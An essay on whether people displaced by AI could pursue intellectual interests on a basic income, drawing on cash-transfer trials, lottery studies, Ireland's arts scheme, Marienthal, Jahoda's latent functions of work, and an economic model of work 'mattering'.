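Recipients in the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, a German basic income trial, slept 1.2 to 2.5 hours more a week, spent 1.3 hours more with friends, and spent more time on recreation, according to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). The project's website puts the gain in time for sleep, exercise and other people at more than five hours a week, although recipients cut their paid work by only about one hour. Either the rest came out of other activities, perhaps housework or television,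 or people overestimated the gain.

The share of people who enrolled in training or education was about 3 percentage points higher among recipients than in the comparison group. In a group of 107, that is about three people. As in America, the number is too small to conclude much from.

The two countries differ more clearly in how people felt. In Germany, life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, a large effect for a cash payment, and most of the gain in wellbeing remained 18 months after the payments stopped. In America, recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year but not after that. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that German recipients felt more in control because the money was theirs alone, and that Germany's health insurance and benefits made it easier for them to change their lives. German recipients did report more autonomy.

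Neither trial could show what people would do if they never had to work again. An American who left a job to study Sanskrit would have had $12,000 a year to live on for three years, and would then have had to look for work with a gap on their CV. Recipients seem to have planned for the payments ending, because they took more steps to find a job as the end approached. Most American pilots have been smaller or shorter. Across the 30 randomised ones that reported employment, the average effect was a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people working, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). Most people sensibly treat payments that last only a few years as a supplement to their livelihood.

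### Lottery winners

A large lottery prize is permanent, and its size doesn't depend on whether the winner works. In a 2017 study of Swedish lottery winners, the economist David Cesarini and colleagues compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. For every $100,000 won, winners earned roughly $1,100 less a year before tax. Earnings fell soon after the win and stayed lower, and the effect differed little by education. So most Swedes who won moderate sums kept working much as before.

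Better-off people may use unearned income to take more free time than the trials suggest. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients with higher household incomes at the start cut their earnings more, and a study of American lottery winners found the same among high earners. A displaced accountant with savings might therefore take more leisure than a warehouse worker given the same unearned income.

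In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference hadn't faded after more than a decade. Their day-to-day happiness and mental health had improved much less, and the extra satisfaction seems to have come mainly from their finances.

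The survey asked people how satisfied they were with their leisure hours, friends, health and home, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. The lottery research therefore covers permanent income, which the trials lacked, but doesn't record what winners did with their time, such as whether they took up astronomy. Lottery players may also be an unusual group in which to look for people who would pursue intellectual interests.

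### Artists with €325 a week

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts is the closest thing to a direct test, because the recipients already had an interest they would pursue for its own sake. Applicants had to show they were working artists or creative arts workers. In 2022 the government chose 2,000 recipients by lot from the roughly 8,200 who qualified. It paid them €16,900 a year, with no limit on other earnings.

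After two years, recipients of Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pilot spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the comparison group, and had made 3.9 more pieces of work in the previous six months. Almost a third of recipients said they were better able to live from their art alone. The Government of Ireland's *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* had already reported less depression and anxiety among recipients.

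The effect of 11 hours a week is far larger than the American and German ones. Recipients cut their work outside the arts by only 3.5 hours, which leaves 7.5 hours to explain. Some of those hours may have come from leisure or from the odd jobs and paperwork that artists do to get by. Others may not be real, because artists reported their own hours to the government every six months, and both groups knew it was deciding whether to continue the scheme. Even if only half of the 11 hours were real, the effect would be several times as large as any in the American trial's time diaries.

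The payment also seems to have helped artists earn more from art. Alma Economics, a consultancy the government commissioned to weigh costs and benefits, estimated that recipients' arts income rose by more than €500 a month, while their income from other work fell by about €280. Artists who cut back on other work can make and sell more art, but mathematicians could not sell the extra theorems they proved, so they would probably depend more on a similar payment.

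The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports that society received €1.39 for every €1 spent. Higher tax receipts and lower welfare payments recovered only part of the state's spending, reducing the cost from €105 million to just under €72 million. The €1.39 compares that reduced cost with about €100 million of benefits. According to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport (2025), almost €80 million of the benefits is a money value that consultants put on the artists' own improved wellbeing. Another €16.9 million is what audiences would be willing to pay for the art. Someone who thinks the state should pay for art but not for artists' happiness would conclude that the scheme's benefits were worth less than its cost.

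Ireland's government decided in its October 2025 budget to replace its basic income pilot for artists with a permanent scheme. In 2026 it again offered 2,000 places, at €325 a week for three years, or about one place for every four artists who qualified in 2022. The government calls the scheme a success but has not expanded it, and recipients know from the start when their payments will end.

The Irish result applies more to displaced mathematicians and scientists than to other people. Recipients had already trained, had colleagues and audiences, and had shown their commitment by making art on low incomes for years. A mathematician who loses a university post is in much the same position, and would very likely use a basic income to keep doing mathematics. A clerk who has never studied mathematics may be curious about it, but the Irish scheme excluded such people by design.

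### Free time that nobody chose

Unemployment already gives many people free time they did not choose. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis used American time diaries from 2003 to 2010 to estimate how people spent the working hours they lost in the Great Recession. About half went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, about 30% to housework and other unpaid work at home, and between 2% and 6% to looking for a job. Time spent on education rose slightly, but by much less than time spent watching television.

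*Life after Work* examines the reasons people gave for not working during a 1970s trial of guaranteed income in Canada. More recipients than before were caring for someone or studying, especially women, and more said they simply didn't want to work. The largest increase was among people who were ill or disabled. None of the recorded reasons describes leaving a job to write or do research, so anyone who did that would have been hard to find in the data.

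Retired people are a larger group and possibly a better one for this question. Their pensions require no work and have no end date. American time-use surveys show that people over 65 watch television for more than four hours a day and read for less than one. Age, illness and habits formed over forty years of coming home tired explain part of that.

A minority of retired people use their free time to study, as Russell hoped people would. Britain's u3a, originally the University of the Third Age, has about 400,000 members who are no longer in full-time work and who teach one another subjects from Latin to geology, without paid staff or exams. For a small annual fee, they have organised for themselves the company that a university provides. They make up about 3% of the country's pensioners, which is far larger than the share of people universities pay to do research, though many members join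 for the walks rather than the study.

*Unemployment and Digital Public Goods Contribution* (Kummer, Slivko and Zhang, 2020) examines whether people wrote more for Wikipedia, which unpaid volunteers produce, when the economic crisis of 2008 to 2010 put Europeans out of work. The researchers compared changes in Wikipedia activity between areas where unemployment rose sharply and areas that avoided such a rise, which removes trends common to both, such as Wikipedia's own growth. Content grew faster in German districts where unemployment rose more, and the effect was stronger across European countries. People also used Wikipedia more to learn things.

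The figures cover districts and countries, not individuals, so some of the new contributors may have been people who kept their jobs on shorter hours, as many Germans did in that crisis, or students who put off looking for work. Either way, people with more free time spent some of it explaining things to strangers. Newcomers can easily contribute to an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because they need no funding or qualifications and other editors correct their work, whereas becoming useful in a field like topology takes much longer.

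In nearly all this research, the people with free time lived among people who were at work, which affects how much that time is worth. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in 2014 that unemployed Americans feel better at weekends, by almost as much as people with jobs do, presumably because friends and family are free then. Similarly, a seminar on a Tuesday afternoon needs other people who are free on Tuesdays. If AI took many people's jobs at once, free time might become more sociable and intellectual clubs easier to fill. Free time might also become less purposeful, if people lost whatever else work gives them besides pay. No trial has given everyone in a town in a rich country enough to live on for long enough to find out.

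### What unpaid people have discovered

A few amateurs have made discoveries that professionals had missed. In 1975 Martin Gardner wrote in Scientific American about the types of convex pentagon that can cover a floor without gaps or overlaps. Marjorie Rice, a San Diego housewife who had studied no mathematics beyond high school, read her son's copy and started looking for more. She invented her own notation for the angles and sides, and by 1977 she had found four new types. In 2017 Michaël Rao used a computer to prove that there are only fifteen.

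In November 2022, David Smith, a retired print technician from Yorkshire, was playing with shapes in a free computer program when he noticed an unusual one with 13 sides. He cut copies out of card, and they seemed to cover the plane without the pattern ever repeating. Mathematicians had looked for such a tile for about half a century. Smith wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and in March 2023 they published a proof with Joseph Myers and Chaim Goodman-Strauss, naming the tile the "hat".

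In 2024, an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled a question in the theory of computing. It proved that the simplest kind of computer, with five internal states, can run for a maximum of 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. Tristan Stérin started the group in 2022 as a doctoral student, and most of the twenty or so main contributors had no academic post in that field. One of them, known only by the username mxdys, completed a proof that a computer could check from start to finish.

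These cases are famous because they are rare, and nobody counts the amateurs who spent decades on a problem and found nothing. They also come from unusual areas of mathematics, where a newcomer can understand the question in an afternoon, test ideas with card or a home computer, and recognise a good answer on sight. Most of mathematics isn't like that. An amateur would need years of training just to read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, let alone improve on it.

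Professionals also gave essential help. Gardner sent Rice's first discovery to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician at Moravian College in Pennsylvania, who deciphered the notation, confirmed the results, and wrote and lectured about them. Smith's proof needed Kaplan's software and Goodman-Strauss's long experience with tilings, although Myers, who did much of the work, was a software developer with a doctorate in mathematics. Student fees and public money paid Schattschneider's and Kaplan's salaries, so amateur mathematics has drawn on the same economic basis as professional mathematics. The Busy Beaver group depended least on this funding, because its members trained each other and used a computer to check their proofs.

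AI could take over some of this help. An AI tutor could have taught Rice the standard notation for tilings in an evening, and could have pointed out mistakes as she worked instead of months later by post. AI could also shorten training. If reaching the research frontier takes 10,000 hours, a person who found 11 hours a week, as the Irish artists did, would need about 17 years. A tutor that halved the hours would cut that to about nine years, which would be realistic for someone who starts at 50.

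Whether AI tutors halve the hours depends on how people use them. Swaminathan's students at Harvard, who do well on homework and badly in exams, seem to have used AI to avoid learning. Someone studying number theory for its own sake has no homework to hand in and so less reason to cheat, and may well do better. But they would have to keep going without the deadlines and classmates that help students persist.

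Recognition may become harder for amateurs to get. An unknown correspondent who sent Gardner a correct new tiling in 1976 had almost certainly worked for it. In 2026 anyone can have AI write a plausible proof, so mathematicians have less reason to read one from a stranger. A computer can check the proof if the amateur can put it into a language like Lean, and AI can help with that too. But Schattschneider, besides checking Rice's tilings, told other people about them in articles and lectures, and the Mathematical Association of America later used one for the floor of its lobby in Washington.

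## What a job provides besides pay

A basic income could replace a researcher's salary, but it could not replace colleagues or readers like Doris Schattschneider. Most research on what jobs give people besides pay concerns people who lost ordinary jobs, few of whom had an intellectual interest to fall back on.

### The village whose factory closed

Marienthal, a village south-east of Vienna, depended on one textile factory, which shut during the Great Depression. About three-quarters of its families ended up on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and published their account in 1933. They classed the families as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. They also found that borrowing from the workers' library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although villagers had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans.

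Russell, writing at about the same time, expected leisure to have the opposite effect, but his proposed four-hour day paid enough to live on. Relief in Marienthal was a fraction of the old wages, so the library figures can't show whether people stopped reading because they had no work or because they were poor and worried.

Jahoda later turned her observations into a theory. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. Income is the obvious reason to have a job, but Jahoda thought jobs also meet five needs that nobody designed them to meet, which she called the *latent functions* of work. Time structure is the timetable a job imposes on the day and week. Social contact means regular dealings with people outside the family. Collective purpose is the sense of being useful to others by taking part in something larger than oneself.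 Status is the respect that comes with having a job. Activity means having things one must do, and Jahoda included it because she believed people tend to be idle unless someone sets them goals.

Jahoda accepted that hobbies and voluntary work could meet some of these needs, but not fully or regularly enough to replace a job. If so, a mathematician on a basic income might keep proving theorems and still have needs that go unmet. The physicist Richard Feynman had a similar worry about posts without teaching, such as those at the Institute for Advanced Study, which are about as close as academic life comes to a basic income. He wrote that he would never accept one, because when he had no ideas he could at least tell himself that he was teaching. Deligne, however, took such a post and stayed.

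*The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 90 sources covering almost 70,000 people. Employed people reported more of all five latent functions than unemployed people, and less financial strain. Each of these benefits was associated with less distress and greater life satisfaction, and money was especially closely tied to satisfaction. Paul and colleagues estimate that money and the latent functions together account for 19% of the variation in people's mental health. These are correlations, so some of the link may run the other way. Someone who is already depressed may be more likely both to lose a job and to feel that their days lack structure.

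### How much of the harm comes from lost income

In panel studies, researchers survey the same people every year, so they can compare each person's answers before and after a job loss. Suppose someone rates their life at 7 out of 10 while employed and 6 after losing the job. If people who lose the same income but keep their jobs typically drop by 0.2 points, then the lost income explains a fifth of the fall and leaves the other four-fifths unexplained.

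The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used surveys of German men of working age from 1984 to 1989 to separate the effect of lost income on life satisfaction from the other effects of unemployment. They found that the other effects were much larger. John Helliwell and Haifang Huang, who compared different Americans instead of following the same ones, concluded that the other harms of unemployment were several times as large as the harm from lower income. That would make them three-quarters or more of the total.

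The share of the harm from job loss that has nothing to do with money is probably smaller than these comparisons suggest. They use a person's current income, but people who lose their job also fear for their income in later years. The comparisons count that fear as unrelated to money, though a basic income that people trusted would remove much of it.

Job loss can also shorten lives. *Work is About More Than Money* (Dijkema and Gunderson, 2019) reviews studies of mass layoffs and factory closures, which the workers' own poor health can't have caused. Swedish men were 44% more likely to die in the first four years after losing their jobs, though women were not. In Denmark, deaths among workers who lost their jobs rose by 80% in the first year. Dijkema and Gunderson wrote the review for Cardus, a Canadian think tank, and want a "work-first" culture, but the figures come from other researchers.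 The figures don't separate the effect of losing work from that of losing pay. One of the studies, by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, found that mortality among Pennsylvania workers rose more for those who lost more earnings.

### Paid work against the same amount of cash

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated work from pay with an experiment in the camps in Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live. The refugees can't legally take formal jobs, and spent about eight hours of their waking day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle.

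The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults to one of three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for the same survey. The employment group earned an average of 450 taka a week by walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what fifteen neighbours were doing. This work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week.

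Employment raised an index of wellbeing, which covered depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures, by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among those with jobs, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial of a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers.

The researchers then offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing, and 55% preferred the unpaid work to receiving 200 taka for answering a brief survey.

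The experiment supports Jahoda's view that work provides more than money, but it gives less support to her list of reasons. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts in advance made no difference to them, and workers talked to only slightly more people than the cash group did. The clearest change was in how valuable they felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher with a job and slightly lower with cash alone, while women ranked themselves higher with either.

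Simply having a job wasn't enough for the refugees, whose wellbeing dropped by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since their last shift. But their willingness to work unpaid suggests that they found the work worthwhile even without a wage. An organised unpaid project might have done as much good, but no group received both cash and such a project. The refugees also had very little else to do, whereas the German cash recipients and Swedish lottery winners, whose satisfaction rose with money alone, mostly already had work.

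### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Ninety years after the factory closed, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl (the municipality that includes Marienthal) who had been out of work for at least nine months. The scheme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening and sewing. Nobody who got an offer after the initial training turned it down.

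Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start work in December 2020 and which in April 2021. They surveyed both groups in February 2021. The table shows the average scores of those still waiting, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, and how much higher the early starters scored.

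| | Still waiting | Gain for early starters |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Status | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Average scores for the five latent functions rose by 0.09. The effect of having a job would be about twice as large, because the early group had been employed for only about half of the period. Only 43 people answered these questions, though, and the gains in social contact, purpose and time structure could easily be due to chance. Symptoms of anxiety and depression didn't clearly improve, unlike in the refugee camp. A year later, participants still scored higher on the whole scale than similar people in nearby towns.

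Kasy and Lehner had no comparison group that received the same money without a job. Early starters had about €390 a month more than those still waiting, a rise of 44%, and the largest improvement was a reduction in financial strain. They doubt that this much money could explain the other improvements, since other studies have found small effects from cash. That seems reasonable for status, but someone who can afford to go out may well see more people.

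One participant, Werner V., was 60, had several university degrees, and had sent out more than 600 job applications in three years. The scheme paid him to document the history of Marienthal with the local museum. It gave him a livelihood and work that a displaced scholar might choose, at a fairly low public cost. Spending across all participants averaged €1,092 per person a month, compared with €850 for similar unemployed people elsewhere.

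### Income and purpose

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), the economist Betsey Stevenson asks what would happen to wellbeing if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks, made paid work unnecessary. Her answer depends on whether wellbeing means satisfaction with life or a sense of purpose.

Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds roughly the same amount of satisfaction. Someone who goes from $10,000 a year to a basic income of $20,000 gains one doubling, while a professor who goes from $80,000 to $20,000 loses two. If this pattern also holds when one person's income changes, a basic income would make poor people more satisfied and most displaced researchers less satisfied, even if their work had given them nothing but pay.

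Stevenson concludes that income by itself does very little for people's sense of purpose. In a Gallup poll of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their life had an important purpose. Stevenson cites the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who found that religion accounts for this difference. In a Japanese government survey, better-off people reported slightly more *ikigai*, roughly the feeling that life is worth living, but volunteering and community activities mattered much more. These surveys compare different people and countries, though, so they don't show what happens when someone stops working.

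Stevenson looks to the history of homemakers for examples of purpose outside paid work. Women whom law and custom kept out of most jobs found purpose in their families, neighbours and congregations, and in running a household well. But their households needed that work. Washing machines and processed food then removed much of the need, though at first people raised their standards for housework instead of spending less time on it. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. In 1963 Betty Friedan described the emptiness many of them felt, and over the following decades millions of women took jobs.

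This history is good evidence that people can find purpose without pay, but it also suggests that they struggle when nobody needs what they do. Stevenson expects knowledge workers to have a similar problem. A researcher living on a basic income would probably have it too, because they would no longer feel that they mattered to others.

### Retirement

Stevenson also writes that lower-income workers gain purpose when they retire, citing *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021). Retired people in that paper's sample of 8,113 older Americans nevertheless scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on purpose than people still working. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) found a similar gap among 558 people in Hawaii, although partly retired people reported as much purpose as those still working. Retirement may not cause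 these gaps, because illness or bereavement can both lower someone's sense of purpose and lead them to retire.

Yemiscigil and colleagues used the rule that Americans can first claim a state pension at 62 to estimate how retirement affects people's sense of purpose. Reaching that age raised the chance of being retired by 17 percentage points. If average purpose also rose by 0.05 standard deviations at 62, and nothing else changed abruptly at that age, the 17 in every 100 people who retired because of the rule would account for the whole rise. Their purpose would have risen by an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The actual estimate, which also uses the later age for a full pension, was 0.29 standard deviations, with a range from 0.04 to 0.54. The gain was clearest in the first four years of retirement.

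The evidence that poorer workers drove this gain is indirect. People who retired because they had reached 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36% less likely to have a degree. The study has no separate estimates for richer and poorer workers, so it can't show whether a professor who enjoyed the job would gain or lose purpose. Interviews with retirees in *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability* fit the idea that the effect depends on the job. A former nurse found it odd to no longer be a nurse, while someone who had disliked their job felt they had lost nothing they wanted to keep.

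Professors seem reluctant to retire. Since 1994, American universities have not been allowed to make professors retire at 70, and the economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Card found that retirements at 70 and 71 then dropped sharply. Most of those who stayed could have lived on a pension, but they also kept their salaries, so this is only partial evidence that they valued the work itself.

A job may also help preserve cognitive ability. Dijkema and Gunderson cite Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis, who found in data from the United States, England and eleven other European countries that early retirement leads to a large decline in cognitive ability. Rohwedder and Willis attribute the decline to most jobs demanding more thought than most retirements do. A retired number theorist who still does number theory every morning should be much less affected.

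### Out of work when others have jobs

Unemployed people may be unhappy partly because others look down on them, which would matter less in a society where few people worked. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but people no longer expected them to have one. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurts less when more of the people around you are unemployed.

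Paul and Batinic (2009) surveyed 998 Germans for *The need for work* and found that students, homemakers and retirees reported about as much status as people with jobs. But these groups reported less time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity, and even unskilled manual workers had more of these than people without jobs. Ending the stigma of not having a job might therefore restore status without replacing these other benefits.

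The stigma explanation fits Marienthal poorly, because most people there were out of work and many still sank into apathy. However, they were poor, they had grown up expecting to work, and the rest of Austria still judged people by their jobs. Retirees are in some ways a better guide to a society with little paid work. Paul and colleagues find that retirees lack the latent functions almost as much as unemployed people do, but retirees have income, and nobody blames them for not working. Yemiscigil and colleagues cite studies in which retirement increased life satisfaction and reduced depression. People can apparently manage without much of what Jahoda listed if they have money and respect. But a 25-year-old who never gets a first job would not have a career to look back on, as retirees do.

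### What researchers get from a university

Of the general needs Jahoda describes, researchers get contact and a timetable from colleagues and seminars, a reason to be useful from students, and status from credit for their results. They also need a library, and many need equipment.

Clubs have supplied several of these things. The Spitalfields Mathematical Society, founded in London in 1717, consisted largely of weavers and other tradesmen who met on Saturday evenings. A member who could answer another's mathematical question had to do so as plainly as possible, and the society lent out books and instruments. It lasted until 1845, when the Royal Astronomical Society absorbed it. The members had company, regular meetings and a library without being employed as mathematicians, although they did have other jobs.

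Libraries are now the easiest of these to replace, at least in mathematics, because authors post most new papers online for free. Equipment is much harder to replace, but in some sciences people can do useful work with very little of it. Members of the American Association of Variable Star Observers have been recording the changing brightness of stars since 1911, and professional astronomers use their observations. The volunteers contribute to a shared project and get credit for it, which is roughly what Jahoda meant by collective purpose and status. Taking part may also help maintain their general sense of purpose. *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?* (Lewis and Hill, 2020) found that older Americans reported more purpose at times when they were more active in their leisure, although feeling purposeful may also make people more active.

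Open-source software projects give credit more precisely than most universities do, because they record who made each change. About a thousand volunteers maintain Debian, a free operating system, and they elect their own leader. But open-source projects often depend on salaries. Fewer than one in ten changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the system that Debian distributes, came from people known to be working unpaid, according to a 2017 count by the Linux Foundation. Companies paid for most of the rest because they needed the software. If AI writes the code, they have less reason to pay for people to work on it together.

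Students are the hardest part of a university job to replace. A displaced professor could teach at Britain's u3a, but few people would commit years to a doctorate in a field with no jobs. A basic income would let some people study the subject anyway. Those students would want to be there, but there would probably be fewer of them, with less reason to finish.

Universities already separate most of these things from pay. Many retired professors become emeritus and often keep a library card, a place at the seminar and sometimes a desk, but draw a pension instead of a salary. This costs the university very little, as long as it already pays other people to organise the seminar, teach the students and keep the building open.

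## Whether an interest keeps its point when machines do it better

An emeritus professor with a pension can afford to pursue intellectual interests, but might still wonder why anyone should spend a year on a question that a machine could answer overnight. The philosopher Lederman asks whether automating work would mean "an irreparable loss of value in human life". For intellectual interests, the answer depends largely on what the person wanted from them. Some people want the activity itself, while others want to understand something, be the first to discover it, or make a difference to other people. Most researchers probably want a mixture, and superior AI affects these aims very differently.

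### What people want from an interest

People solve newspaper crosswords because they enjoy the search, even though the editor already has the solution and a chatbot could fill in the grid in seconds. They don't do it to be first or to help anyone, so an activity can be worth doing even when somebody else already knows the answer. A retired number theorist who enjoys spending a morning on an equation could keep that enjoyment whatever AI can do.

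The temptation to ask a machine for the answer may still spoil an interest, though. The mathematicians Avigad (2026) talks to in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* seem more worried about how mathematics will feel than about their jobs. They love getting lost in a problem in the shower or at a blackboard with a colleague, and it is hard to keep struggling when ChatGPT can answer in seconds. Crossword solvers resist the same temptation, but setters make their puzzles easy enough to finish over breakfast. Nobody has made sure that a research problem can be solved, so someone who has been stuck on one for eight months has a much stronger reason to ask ChatGPT.

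Understanding is harder for a machine to take away. If some people learn a proof from AI, that doesn't spoil the understanding of those who worked it out themselves. Those who worked it out usually understand more, because a reader who has never struggled with a problem tends to miss why the solution is clever. AI can explain a proof as many times as a reader needs, so it may well increase how much mathematics people understand. William Thurston, whom Michael Harris quotes in Boston Review, thought that mathematicians' real achievement was human understanding. By that standard, mathematicians still have work to do on a proof that no human has read.

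The cable car does remove one reason to walk. Someone carrying medicine to a patient in a hut at the summit should take it rather than climb for the sake of the achievement.

Someone who unknowingly rediscovers a theorem has the activity, understanding and excitement of discovery without being first. Srinivasa Ramanujan worked largely alone in India before he came to Cambridge in 1914, and G. H. Hardy later estimated that about two-thirds of his best Indian work was rediscovery. Those rediscoveries were still worthwhile, because they made him the mathematician who went on to prove new things.

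Most mathematicians in Ramanujan's position would want to know that others had already proved their results, which suggests that they care about actually being first. If only the feeling of discovery mattered, it would be kinder not to tell them. AI makes this worse than rediscovery did, because a person can now guess before starting that a machine will get there sooner. A person can still be the first human to prove or understand something. Runners accept a similar prize when they compete to be the fastest human, and they don't mind that horses are faster. Rado, who writes the blog Rado's Radical Reflections, describes one culture of mathematics as a sport in which a person struggles with a problem for years and finally triumphs, and expects AI to affect each culture differently.

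People who pursue an interest to make a difference have the most to lose when machines do it better, though they may have been making less of a difference than they thought. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently and sent Darwin an essay about it in 1858. Without Darwin, biologists would have had the idea at about the same time, but not the mass of evidence he collected for it. If a chemist's discovery would otherwise have come two years later, the chemist's contribution is two years' use of it, and AI that could make the discovery next week cuts that to a week.

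### When income makes up for mattering

In the LessWrong post *what if people value their work mattering*, an economist builds a small model of the feeling that research is less worth doing because AI usually gets there first. Unlike enjoyment of an activity, this feeling is not easy to add to an economic model, so the economist measures mattering by the marginal product of labour, the extra output that a little more work produces.

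In the model, capital can go into machines that work by themselves or into equipment that helps people. If the exponent on capital is 1/3, output is

Y = A × K₁ + K₂^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K₁ is the capital in full automation, and A is what each unit of it produces. K₂ is the capital that helps people, and L is their labour. The second term is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in which people produce more when they have more equipment, but each extra piece helps less than the one before. Mattering is then

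m = (2/3) × (K₂/L)^(1/3)

Suppose there are 8 units of capital and 1 of labour. If all the capital helps people, output is 2 and mattering is 1.33. The last unit of capital adds 1/12 to output, so nobody invests in full automation until A, the output of each fully automated unit, is above 1/12. If A rises to 1/3, investors move capital into full automation until the last unit still helping people also adds 1/3. That leaves 1 unit helping people and 7 in full automation. Output rises to 3.33, which makes everyone two-thirds richer because they share it equally. Mattering falls by half, to 0.67.

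Whether that is a good trade depends on how well income can replace mattering. Imagine three people with different tastes, where c is income. An accountant finds the two easy to exchange, and has wellbeing of

(½√c + ½√m)²

An engineer and a mathematician do not, and have wellbeing of

1 ÷ (w/c + (1 − w)/m)

The weight on income, w, is 0.9 for the engineer and 0.5 for the mathematician. The table shows what happens to each as automation improves. The wellbeing figures can be compared only within a column.

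| A | Income | Mattering | Accountant | Engineer | Mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 or less | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 1/6 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 1.75 | 2.38 | 1.11 |
| 4/3 | 11.00 | 0.33 | 3.79 | 2.62 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 96.11 | 0.11 | 25.69 | 1.10 | 0.22 |

The accountant's wellbeing falls slightly at first and then rises without limit. The mathematician's falls at every step, and no amount of money makes up for it, because (1 − w)/m grows without limit as mattering approaches zero. The engineer's is highest when A is about 0.8, so the engineer would like AI to stop advancing there. All three lose wellbeing just after A passes 1/12, because moving capital to full automation then adds almost nothing to output but immediately reduces mattering. The engineer's dip is too brief to show in the table.

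The market wouldn't stop at the point the engineer prefers, because investors respond to output and earn nothing from people's work mattering. A wage subsidy wouldn't help, since it would raise people's pay without raising what their work adds. More capital wouldn't help either, because at any given A every extra unit would go into full automation.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their current salary or less, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. Among the third of workers who valued their job mainly for its purpose, learning or contribution, nearly one in four refused every offer. The median person in this group wanted 80% of their salary to leave, compared with 70% among people who worked mainly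 for the money.

These answers suggest that most people are closer to the accountant. But the question was hypothetical, and it imagined one person leaving a job while others kept theirs. Someone who takes the money can still be useful elsewhere, perhaps as a volunteer, whereas in the model nobody's work matters much anywhere. Jacobs, whose survey Google DeepMind supported, also finds that the people most attached to their jobs would be the most likely to look for volunteering or similar activities if they had the income but could no longer do the job.

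### Whether marginal product measures mattering

The economist admits that marginal product is an imperfect measure of how much a worker matters. A surgeon produces more in a well-equipped hospital than in a tent, but few people would think the surgeon in the tent matters less. A worker's marginal product also depends heavily on what colleagues are doing.

In Restrepo's model of full automation, wages equal marginal product, and total wages never fall below their level before AI. By this measure, strangely, people's work would on average matter as much as ever, even though they would produce almost none of the economy's output. The LessWrong post is more pessimistic because, in its scenario, automation draws away the equipment that people were using. The same competition for scarce resources weakens Restrepo's proof. But I doubt that a scientist in Restrepo's world would feel that their work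 mattered. People seem to consider how much their contribution adds, but also how it compares with the whole or with what would have happened without them.

Work can also feel worthwhile for reasons much simpler than its output. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) call work meaningful if somebody acknowledges it or it has some purpose. They paid students to build small Lego figures, with slightly less for each additional one. For some students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next. At the same rates of pay, the first group built an average of 10.6 figures and the second built 7.2. None of the figures had any economic value, so marginal product can't explain the gap. Having AI redo your work in seconds might feel like watching the experimenter take the figures apart. But the result is also somewhat encouraging,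 because it took very little to make the work seem worth doing.

*What is Meaningful Work?* (De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti, 2025) finds in American data that the most effective source of meaning at work is having an effect on other people. A mathematician who can no longer add to mathematics could still find meaning this way by teaching, if students want a human teacher.

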